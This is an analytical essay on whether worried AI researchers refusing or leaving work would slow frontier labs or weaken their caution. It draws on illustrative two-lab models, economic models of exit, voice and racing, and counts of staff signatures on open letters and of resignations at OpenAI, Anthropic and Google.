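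If A fills the empty posts, it avoids the delay, but the worried share of its staff drops further, from 25 to 22 per cent, because the newcomers are less worried than the people who stayed. To get back to 40 per cent, A would have to fill all 200 posts with worried people. The table also assumes that new hires start at once and are as good as the people they replace. If good researchers are as scarce as Alexander believes, this understates the delay.

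A three-month strike shortens lab A's lead by about a quarter of a month and doesn't change the share of its staff who are worried. If A's 200 refusers instead stay and do only safety work, its lead still falls to 2.0 months, but the lab gains 200 safety researchers.

When B's refusers move to A, the cautious lab gains both speed and worried staff. The forum user who suggested leaving OpenAI for Anthropic had roughly this in mind. But the move doesn't delay any goal, because A reaches its own slightly sooner. It would therefore appeal to someone who wants to protect the cautious lab's lead, but not to someone who wants the whole industry to slow down.

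In the last row, researchers are no longer interchangeable. If the people who refuse are twice as productive as their colleagues, A loses more than half of its lead within a year. The share of worried staff is a poor measure of this loss, because the lab may also have lost the people its managers listened to most.

### When AI does more of the research

The exponent on staff will change if AI systems take over much of the work. Whitfill and Wu (2025) illustrate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* with a model in which the speed at which a lab improves its algorithms depends on its research computing power and its total labour. Once an AI system can fully replace a human researcher, total labour is the number of people plus the number of AI copies the lab can run.

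Suppose labs A and B each have AI copies that do the work of another 1,000 researchers. When 200 people refuse at A, it loses 10 per cent of its labour instead of 20. Under the same square-root rule as before, its lead after a year is 2.5 months and it reaches its goal 0.6 months late. If the copies do the work of 9,000 researchers, A loses only 2 per cent of its labour, its lead is 2.9 months and the delay is about four days.

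Lowering the exponent directly has much the same result.

| Exponent on staff | A's lead after a year (months) | Delay to A's 12-month goal (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

None of these changes affects the worried share, which falls to 25 per cent at A whatever the exponent is, because it depends only on who leaves. As AI takes over more of the research, a refusal therefore reduces the cautious lab's lead by less and causes less delay worldwide, but the worried share of the people who still make the decisions falls just as far. At that stage the composition effect would be most of what remains of the objection. It could even become more important, since fewer people would be directing much more work.

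The exponent on staff may not fall steadily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, some of which only humans can do. Better technology gets more AI research out of each unit of computing power and also reduces the share of human-only tasks. If the AI work speeds up while that share hardly shrinks, the human tasks limit the pace of the whole. Each remaining researcher then matters more, and in the extreme case the exponent rises to 1 and A's lead falls to 1.2 months. A refusal could have the most effect just before the labs automate the last few tasks.

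Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, a lab can largely make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, and if it is 0, the lab needs both in fixed proportions. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the labs changed their mix of staff and chips as salaries rose relative to the price of computing.

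Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power of 2.58. If this is right, a lab that lost 200 researchers could spend their salaries on chips and recover much of its speed. But large models need large experiments, and when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the biggest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate was -0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If the elasticity is 0, a lab that is short of researchers can't speed up by buying chips, and losing some researchers wouldn't slow a lab that is short of chips.

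The data do not show which version is correct. The staff counts include operations and product staff, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Neither the data nor most of the two-lab example accounts for differences in researchers' ability. There is therefore no reliable estimate of the central number in the example, which is how much a lab slows when a given fraction of its researchers stops work.

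### Leaving and objecting

The worried share would matter little if worried staff had no influence. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse, either of which might influence it. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice.

Hirschman described cases where exit weakens voice. The customers who care most about quality tend to notice a decline first and leave first, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. The Nigerian railways, one of his examples, stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The most demanding customers switched to lorries, so the railways lost their loudest critics. Losing revenue did not force the managers to improve, because they could count on public money. He saw a similar danger in public schools when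 the parents who care most about education move their children to private ones.

This is very close to the evaporative cooling argument, but it adds a reason why the effect could be larger than the fall in headcount. Suppose, as another invented input, that A's managers reverse a decision only when at least 30 per cent of the researchers object to it. Before the refusal, the worried 40 per cent can stop a reckless release by themselves, but afterwards they make up only 25 per cent and cannot. At B, the worried researchers were already below the threshold, so the refusal takes away no such power. If dissent instead works through a few well-placed people, the refusal may weaken it more at B, because B had fewer of them.

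The railway comparison is weaker when departures harm the organization. Hirschman's managers could ignore departing customers because someone else covered the loss, but a lab that cannot replace its best researchers has a strong reason to keep them. Hirschman also thought that voice is more powerful when people can credibly threaten to leave. If worried staff would never quit, executives can safely ignore them, and heeding the objection to refusal would preserve insiders who have little influence.

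Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. Hirschman noticed that it can also keep them too long when the organisation produces something harmful to everyone. An official who resigns from a government still lives with its policies, unlike a customer who stops buying a bad car, and may decide that the worse things get, the more important it is to stay. A researcher who expects a lab's AI to endanger the whole world is in the same position, because resigning wouldn't protect them from it.

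Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice, since customers stop buying to change a policy and promise to come back if it changes. A strike at an AI lab fits this description better than a mass resignation does. A lab facing a strike still has a reason to listen, because it gets its critics back if it gives way.

### Boycotts and shareholder votes

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) turns Hirschman's distinction into a mathematical model of polluting companies. Each company can stay dirty and cause harm h, or pay d to become clean. Becoming clean is good for society if h is greater than d. The people in the model give others' welfare a weight λ, where 0 means complete selfishness and 1 means caring about others as much as about oneself.

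They illustrate λ with a doctor who can get a Covid vaccine. The vaccine is worth 20 to the doctor and 100 to the people the doctor would otherwise infect. If it costs the doctor 30, a selfish doctor refuses it, but any doctor with λ above 0.1 accepts. The model assumes people decide about boycotts the same way, by weighing the consequences rather than out of duty.

Exit in the model means selling a dirty company's shares or boycotting its products. Either lowers the company's value and gives its managers a reason to clean it up. But selfish people partly undo the effect by buying the shares or goods that others avoid. Only people whose public-spiritedness, λ, is above a cutoff take part, and the cutoff depends on what everyone else does. If even the most public-spirited people would not pay most of the cost of cleaning up by themselves, nobody takes part and no company changes.

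Broccardo and colleagues focus on consumers but call worker boycotts "conceptually similar". PIDE's *A Talk with a Nobel Laureate*, a report of a lecture by Hart, also describes refusing to work for a dirty company as exit. At an AI lab, the selfish people who undo the effect of exit are those who take the jobs that others refuse. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse or more expensive these replacements become as more people refuse.

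The cutoff makes premise 2 more exact. The people who refuse are those who care most about the consequences and also think their refusal will change something. A worried researcher may stay if they expect to be replaced immediately or expect too few others to join.

People who refuse on principle would not necessarily persuade these researchers to follow. Hart (2021) considers consumers he calls Kantian, who boycott whatever the consequences. He finds that nobody else joins them, however many Kantian consumers there are, when other people are not very altruistic and the harm is less than twice the cost of preventing it. Under the same conditions, conscientious objectors at a lab would not start a mass refusal.

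Voice works much better than exit in the model, because it takes the form of a binding shareholder vote. A shareholder who owns a tiny part of each company loses almost nothing when one company becomes clean, so even very slight concern for others (a very small λ) is enough to make them vote for whatever is best for society. If most shareholders care about others at all, the vote gives the best outcome.

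A calculation about the chemical company DuPont shows why small holdings matter. In 1984 DuPont had to choose between polluting the Ohio River with a toxic substance and burning it. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of DuPont, so it would have borne $3.8 million of the cost and preferred pollution if its λ was below about 0.01. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

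AI researchers usually have no such vote. They can complain, organise petitions and argue with managers, but the model leaves these out, so its good result for voting does not show that staff should stay and complain instead of refusing. Even if staff could vote, they might not choose to slow the lab down. A researcher whose savings are mostly in the lab's shares could lose a lot if it slowed, and so is more like the Bronfman family than the diversified investor.

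A binding vote, however, would require much less concern from each researcher than a refusal does. Only 10 per cent of the researchers at B are worried, and fewer still will give up their pay. But if most of the rest cared slightly about the public and had little to lose, B's staff could still vote for caution. Where most people are purely selfish, a vote achieves nothing, and Broccardo and colleagues find that exit works better.

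They also find that exit can make society worse off. People may boycott a company into becoming clean even when that costs more than the harm it prevents, because their private reasons for joining the boycott do not match the benefit to everyone. The model has no race, though, so a dirty company does not become more dangerous when a cleaner competitor slows down. This is therefore a different danger from the one Alexander describes.

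### How a shorter lead could reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The probability that its AI works as intended equals its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

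A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, and for a team with enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses safety of 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.6 chance of getting 0.5, which is also worth 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any safer than 0.6, the second team would want to overtake it.

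Suppose that a refusal cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.2, the same proportion as A's loss in the two-lab example. The leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 60 per cent. The relative-speed effect can therefore raise the risk even if A still finishes ahead of the careless lab, B, because A takes less care when B is closer.

The result changes if the teams dislike each other less. With enmity of 0.2, the leader can maintain complete safety with a lead of either 0.3 or 0.2, so the refusal does no harm. In this model, more trust between the labs would therefore make a walkout less dangerous. A joint refusal might build some trust if staff at rival companies organised it together. Nobody has measured enmity between AI labs, and there is no obvious way to convert months of lead into the model's units of capability.

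The model by Armstrong and colleagues also has no cautious lab. Its teams differ in capability but have the same preferences, so which team leads makes no difference to safety. The model supports the part of premise 5 about leads but not the part about attitudes. It also implies, as Alexander's argument does not, that a refusal at a cautious lab in second place widens the gap and makes the leader safer. In this model, a walkout at Anthropic would reduce safety if Anthropic were ahead of OpenAI and increase it if Anthropic were behind. Outsiders cannot easily tell which lab is ahead when the labs keep their strongest models private.

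More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 83 per cent for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 88 per cent for three. Staff who leave a lab to start a safer one could therefore do harm even if none of their former colleagues became less careful.

Information can also increase the danger. If the two teams knew nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, the chance of disaster would be 75 per cent. Other labs learn from a public walkout that a competitor has slowed down, and perhaps by how much. Yet Broccardo and colleagues assume that people can commit to a boycott and that everyone can see who has joined, and they say that exit works even less well without those conditions. The publicity that organisers need to get people to join could make rivals race harder.

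### What decides whether the lead shrinks

In the two-lab example, A's lead shrinks if a refusal slows A more than it slows B. If both labs depend equally on their staff, the lab that loses the larger fraction of its research effort, after any replacement, slows more. A's share of worried staff is four times B's, so A loses the larger fraction unless B's worried staff are at least four times as likely to refuse, or are much more productive or harder to replace.

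Surveys give some evidence of what share of staff are worried, but nobody seems to have measured how many would refuse at each lab. Petitions are a poor substitute, because signing one is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a job. The cutoff in *Exit versus Voice* suggests that the number of refusers could also change quickly once people saw others joining.

The exponent on staff normally changes only the size of the effect, but it can change the direction if one lab has automated more of its research than the other. Suppose the exponent is 0.1 at A and still 0.5 at B. After losing 200 people, A runs at 97.8 per cent of its old pace. After losing 50, B runs at 97.5 per cent. The lead stays at about 3 months even though four times as many people refused at A, the cautious lab.

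The example treats people's views as fixed. If seeing colleagues leave made the remaining staff more worried, the share of worried staff could rise even if the most worried people refused. Nobody has measured the views of replacement hires at the frontier labs or how the remaining staff's views change.

The effect of a lower worried share on safety is even harder to judge. The fall from 40 to 25 per cent at A could be disastrous if the worried staff had been blocking a reckless decision, or make almost no difference if managers had stopped listening to them a year earlier.

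## Counts and surveys of where safety-minded researchers work

The largest public count of worried staff comes from Pacing the Frontier, an open letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development across all the leading companies, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, reported signatures from nearly a dozen firms at launch. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures in early August, and Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 1,300" in September, so most signatories signed within days.

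The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the public list under the title *Pacing the Frontier* on launch day, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. That leaves 18 from all other companies combined, including Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Thinking Machines.

Whether this supports premise 1, that safety-minded people cluster at the cautious labs, depends on which labs count as cautious. If only Anthropic does, slightly more than half of the signatories work elsewhere. If OpenAI and Google also count, 93 per cent work at a cautious lab. The second figure matters more for Plan C, because a walkout by everyone on the list would take people from all three leading labs and very few from the labs behind them. But staff at Chinese labs had little reason to sign a letter to the US government, so their absence is poor evidence that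 they aren't worried.

### Signatures per employee

Because larger companies have more potential signatories, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided each company's signature count on the evening of 28 July by its number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. At Anthropic, 546 of 5,567 people had signed, or 9.8 per cent. The rate was 3.3 per cent at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9 per cent at Google (199 of 10,219). Anthropic's rate is about three times OpenAI's and five times Google's, not far from the fourfold difference between the two invented labs.

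Mowshowitz takes the 10,219 in the Google figure to be the staff of Google DeepMind, but the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Google as a whole had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Lee (2026), so about 0.1 per cent of them signed.

Premise 1 is about researchers, but LinkedIn's totals also include sales staff, recruiters and lawyers, some of whom signed too. If researchers make up the same proportion of signatories at each company, OpenAI's researchers signed at a higher rate than Anthropic's only if researchers are nearly three times as large a share of Anthropic's staff as of OpenAI's. OpenAI might well have a larger sales force for its size, but that would be a very big difference between two companies in the same business.

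At these rates, if every signatory at Anthropic and OpenAI stopped work for a year, and speed followed the square-root rule from the two-lab example, Anthropic would lose about 0.6 months of progress and OpenAI about 0.2. Anthropic would therefore lose roughly 12 days relative to OpenAI. This could be a serious underestimate. Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed, and if the signatories are mostly senior researchers, each may do the work of several colleagues. But few signatories have indicated that they would stop work at all.

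### What it took to sign

Signing required very little agreement about what should happen next. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed while being "not in favor of stopping". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at the same company, thinks people may urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown soon, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. The Decoder also reported that the signatories' comments disagreed with each other. Carroll sounds more like a potential refuser than viemccoy does, but the total counts them equally. Carroll was also writing about agreements between countries, not about walking out.

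The text even includes part of the case against a walkout at one lab, because it describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Someone who accepts every premise of the objection could sign the text without inconsistency.

Some very worried people may not have signed the letter because they found it too weak. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it was "softpedaling" and hid the danger of extinction behind phrases such as "emerging risks". He does not work at a lab, but a lab employee who agreed with him might have declined to sign.

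Employers' attitudes also affected how safe it was to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that, of the other two companies, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

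Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore rank in roughly the same order by company support for the letter as by the share of staff who signed it. Part of the gap between Anthropic and Google may reflect whether staff felt permitted to sign more than how worried they were. Consistent with this, about a third of Google's signatories withheld their names, by a rough count of akrolsmir's list, compared with around a fifth at Anthropic and OpenAI. But permission does not easily explain the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, since both companies publicly backed the letter.

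The list also gives some signatories' jobs. About a third of the named signatories at Meta listed jobs in safety, security or evaluation. If they stopped work, Meta would lose much of its testing but not much speed. Several signatories at OpenAI work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, or on reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good results. Most of Anthropic's signatories gave no job or only the title "Member of Technical Staff", which could mean either kind of work. A count of safety-minded employees can therefore overstate how much a less cautious lab would slow down if they refused to work, because they may not do the work that determines its speed.

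### Letters with other demands

An earlier and much more demanding statement, from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists signatures from six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind, four of OpenAI and none of Meta or xAI. Among the eight companies it covers, the only company leader to sign was the chief executive of Z.ai, which got a D- in the *AI Safety Index*.

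The figures of six, five and four are too close to rank the labs, but they suggest that support falls sharply when people have to ask for an actual halt. However, the two letters are nine months apart, and the attack on Hugging Face happened in between, so some who signed in July might now support a ban as well.

Staff at Google and OpenAI organised around a different issue in February 2026. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without a human operator, and Anthropic had refused. In a letter called We Will Not Be Divided, Google and OpenAI employees asked their own companies to refuse too. Lee counted 176 signatories from Google and 47 from OpenAI on the Friday of the Pentagon's deadline. Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*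 later put the total at nearly 1,000.

The table divides the signatures on all three letters by the same headcounts, most of which date from July 2026. The labs were probably smaller when the earlier letters were signed, so the table likely understates the rates for those letters somewhat.

| Letter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, as a share of DeepMind's staff | Google, as a share of all its staff |
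|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | 6 (0.1%) | 4 (0.04%) | 5 (0.05%) | not counted |
| We Will Not Be Divided, early count | not invited | 47 (0.4%) | 176 (1.7%) | 176 (0.09%) |
| Pacing the Frontier, launch day | 546 (9.8%) | 350 (3.3%) | 199 (1.9%) | 199 (0.1%) |

Google's signing rate for the Pentagon letter is well above OpenAI's if its signatures are divided by DeepMind's headcount, but well below if they are divided by all of Google's. The second comparison is fairer because anyone with a Google email address could sign, though people who work on AI probably had more reason to sign than the rest.

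The raw numbers of signatories also change with the subject. Google had nearly four signatories for each one at OpenAI in February, but OpenAI had many more than Google in July. Staff who object to military work and staff who fear losing control of AI may be partly different people. An organiser seeking a refusal at several labs might get more support at Google by including military contracts, but would then have to bargain for two sets of demands.

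Figures for the number of people a group represents are much less useful. In the same dispute, labour groups representing more than 700,000 workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made a similar appeal, according to Futurism's *AI Workers, and Even CEOs, Suddenly Turning Against the Trump Administration*. That figure counts everyone the groups represent, whether or not they agreed to the appeal.

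The organisers of We Will Not Be Divided thought that a count could itself change what people do. They accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). A long public list might likewise embolden worried researchers who expect too few others to join a refusal, even though each signer gave up very little by signing.

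### Letters that put more at risk

The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 had far fewer signatories and was probably riskier to sign. TIME describes the 13 signatories as current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while The Hill also lists Anthropic as an employer and notes that six stayed anonymous. The signatories asked the labs to let staff take safety concerns to boards, regulators and the public without retaliation. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TIME that speaking out might cost him shares worth millions of dollars, although OpenAI had by then said it would not enforce the agreement that put them at risk.

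Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the 2024 letter, arguing that the company's safety work depended on colleagues trusting each other to keep confidences. Two years later he signed Pacing the Frontier, which his employer supported. His two decisions show why someone signing a letter their employer supports is weak evidence that they would defy their managers.

Thirteen signatories are too few to compare labs. But if Anthropic's staff had been much readier than others to act on their worries, more of them might have signed. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's staff had the most reason to sign, because the letter followed a dispute about OpenAI's treatment of people who left.

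After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought him back and resigned. This is the clearest large example of readiness to quit, though it had nothing to do with slowing AI down. The employees took unusually little risk because Microsoft had offered them jobs, but the letter shows that nearly all the staff of a frontier lab can commit to a joint walkout within days.

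An OpenAI paper on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, had ten authors, one of whom had left the company before the 2023 letter. A forum user found that five of the other nine had signed it, compared with about 90 per cent of the company. The sample is tiny, and people may have had many reasons for not signing. The count is at least a reminder that staff can organise to protect a chief executive whom some of their most safety-minded colleagues distrust. Another forum user has questioned whether a union of AI workers would be more cautious than their bosses, since many engineers might want to go faster because they enjoy the work or own shares.

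### Surveys of worry and of willingness to stop

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who would never sign a letter. The best known are by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled machine-learning researchers several times. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Fortune reports the same median for the 2022 survey, and a median of 10 per cent for a question specifically about people losing control of AI.

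The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. This fits the forum user's suspicion, from the earlier debate about quitting, that only a few researchers are extremely worried. But the surveys covered the whole field, so they do not show whether that minority works at Anthropic, at Meta or at a university.

*Views on AI Existential Risk* also shows how misleading a self-selected group can be. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. Changes to the wording and two more years of AI progress explain part of the difference. Even so, an organiser who judged support for a refusal by the people who come to meetings would probably overestimate it greatly.

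A high estimate of the risk also doesn't mean that someone would stop work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal for a conditional pledge, suggests surveying lab employees on whether they would sign such a pledge and, if not, what would prevent them. This survey would test premise 2 far better than any of the letters, especially if it also measured how worried people were.

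Several of the barriers to refusal described in the proposal have little to do with how worried researchers are. Some researchers could not afford to lose their income for months. Foreign staff in the United States on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. Researchers in China might lose their jobs and also draw government attention. A frightened engineer on a visa may be less ready to refuse than a mildly worried U.S. citizen with savings. Even if Premise 2 is true on average, it could be a poor predictor of who would refuse to work.

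AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has run an anonymous survey with Coventry University. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The survey covers the concerns they might raise, the barriers to speaking up, and how their companies handle complaints. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it does not compare or rank companies. This protects respondents, but it makes AIWI's promised report unlikely to show which companies have the most worried staff. The listed topics also don't include willingness to stop work.

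Public counts probably miss many people who are already willing to take some risk. In a separate collection of cases where AI company insiders raised concerns, AIWI found six named people and 16 anonymous cases. The Irish Times reported that after Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee told colleagues in a private chat that Coxon had only made public "what we've all been saying". Some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, which suggests that signing them had become routine.

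### Moves between labs

Worried researchers could also become concentrated at certain labs by changing employers. Jan Leike and William Saunders both left OpenAI in 2024, and Pacing the Frontier lists them as Anthropic employees. The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon also worked at both companies. These cases fit premise 1, but three well-known people cannot establish a pattern. A proper test would compare the number of researchers moving in each direction with the size of each lab, and find out how many moved for better pay or more computing power.

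Impatience can also affect where researchers work. One participant in the forum discussion about unions recalled news articles saying that some staff had left Google for companies such as OpenAI because they found Google too slow and cautious. This recollection is not a count, but if many people left for that reason, Google would have ended up with a higher share of cautious people without any of them becoming more worried, and its rivals would have ended up with more of the impatient ones. Google's low signing rate in 2026 does not show this effect, though weaker support from its management may hide it.

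When researchers move to a safer lab, a refusal at several companies becomes harder to organise. Those who follow the advice to quit OpenAI and join Anthropic help make premise 1 true, but they leave fewer people at OpenAI who might join in if Anthropic's staff stopped work. Another participant in the discussion made the same point about unions.

### Whether trust keeps worried staff at work

Even if Anthropic has the most worried staff, they may not be the most willing to refuse. They may trust their employer more than worried people elsewhere do, and think their own work makes a good outcome more likely. A researcher at a lab with a worse reputation has less reason to think so. If this is right, that trust counts against premise 2, and a refusal might slow the less cautious labs at least as much as the cautious one.

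On Trask's figures, if a tenth of Anthropic's signatories refused, the company would lose about 55 people, or 1 per cent of its staff. OpenAI would lose the same proportion of its staff if about 103 people refused, which is 29 per cent of its signatories. Google would lose that proportion, using DeepMind's headcount, if about 100 people refused, which is half of its signatories. Worried staff would therefore have to be about three times as ready to refuse at OpenAI as at Anthropic, and five times as ready at Google, to cancel the relative-speed effect. A smaller difference in readiness would be enough if the signing rates exaggerate how much more worried Anthropic's staff are.

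Some evidence supports the idea. Saunders told TIME that Altman was very uncomfortable with oversight, and the signatories of Right to Warn mostly came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that in May 2026 Google DeepMind's British staff became the first employees of a frontier lab to vote for a union. They did so over military contracts. Anthropic, the cautious lab in this case, had refused such a contract without the limits it wanted. Its staff therefore had much less reason to organise on that issue, and their inaction is not evidence that they were unwilling to act.

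Trust in Anthropic is far from complete, however. Coxon signed Pacing the Frontier as an Anthropic employee and quit six weeks later. Others who distrust their employer may also leave before anyone organises a refusal. OpenAI lost several of its most openly worried researchers in 2024, so those who stayed or joined later may trust it more than those who left did. Some of those who left now work at Anthropic. Because they have already given up one job over safety, they may be more willing than most to quit again.

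## What happened when staff left and when labs paused

If the composition effect is strong, a lab should become less careful after its most worried people leave. OpenAI has the longest record to check, because several safety researchers left it in 2024.

### OpenAI after 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, left OpenAI in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. He also refused to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned in the same week in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

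Some of what followed fits the objection to refusal. Within days of Leike and Sutskever leaving, OpenAI broke up the team they had led and moved its members to other teams. It had promised that team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. When Miles Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI also closed the team he had headed, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for very powerful AI.

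The departures may not have caused this. Leike said his team had already struggled for months to get enough computing power, which was one of his reasons for resigning, so OpenAI had apparently stopped listening before he left. Nobody can know what would have happened if these people had stayed, and Leike might have lost his team anyway.

Anthropic is a rough comparison for OpenAI. It hired Leike and later Saunders, yet reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* found that both labs had weakened their earlier promises to pause. If Anthropic weakened its promises while gaining worried staff, departures are unlikely to be the main reason OpenAI did the same. OpenAI has since hired some safety staff too. Alberto mentions Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk and moved there from Anthropic.

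The departures also made it easier for others to speak. Kokotajlo refused to sign his non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. After the press learned about these agreements in May 2024, the company said it would not enforce them. The Right to Warn letter came out the next month.

### How many people left in protest

In early 2025, forum writers disagreed about why safety staff had left the labs. One had talked to many people who quit because they thought their company was too careless, but would not usually describe them as having left "in protest". According to this writer, most had found the company a very unpleasant place to work and thought their research would go better elsewhere, and most did not criticise the company directly after leaving.

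A second writer thought only one or two safety people had quit a leading lab in protest at its policies. A third counted about six who had attacked OpenAI's attitude to risk when announcing their departure, and named Kokotajlo, Saunders, Brundage, Steven Adler and Richard Ngo among those who left with a big public message. One of those named then joined the discussion and said that distrust of OpenAI's leaders had been a significant factor in his decision to leave, but that its safety policies had not.

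The composition effect doesn't depend on why a worried researcher leaves, because the lab has one fewer worried person either way. The reason matters much more for premise 2, that more worried people are readier to refuse. Someone who leaves for a better place to do research has not shown that they would give up work to slow a lab down.

The same writers also disagreed about how much a few worried staff can achieve inside a careless, rushed company. They imagined ten safety researchers among about 1,000 researchers, and their estimates of the share of computing power this group could get ranged from 0.3 to 3 per cent. One critic thought the group could do almost nothing useful without making somebody else's work harder. Another doubted that ten safety researchers chosen at random would accomplish much, but thought ten well-chosen ones might.

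If the critics are right, a careless lab loses little safety when its few worried people leave. The first writer was more hopeful, and usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, but made an exception for Anthropic, where so many others would try to put safeguards in place that one more person adds much less. On this view, a single departure does the least harm at the cautious lab, though that would stop being true if enough people left.

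### Two resignations in 2026 and what followed

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. In his letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not give a specific reason for leaving (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

The same month, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to include the condition about a lead, and it refused the Pentagon's demands. Only the first decision looks like a loss of caution. Sharma's departure probably caused neither, since rewriting such a policy takes longer than a few weeks and Anthropic's top executives had to answer the Pentagon themselves.

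Entrepreneur magazine describes Sharma's exit as part of a wave. Zoë Hitzig quit OpenAI the same week with a New York Times essay about the company's advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate users, and two co-founders left xAI within 24 hours. Counting all four as people who left because they were worried would combine quite different complaints, and some of them may not have had a safety complaint at all.

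Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind is much better documented. After more than two years working on AI safety there, he left over military contracts, having tried for months to change the company's position. According to The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the company's head. Turner says that legal experts praised it but that senior policy staff left it unaddressed until Google had signed. He did persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to co-sign a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

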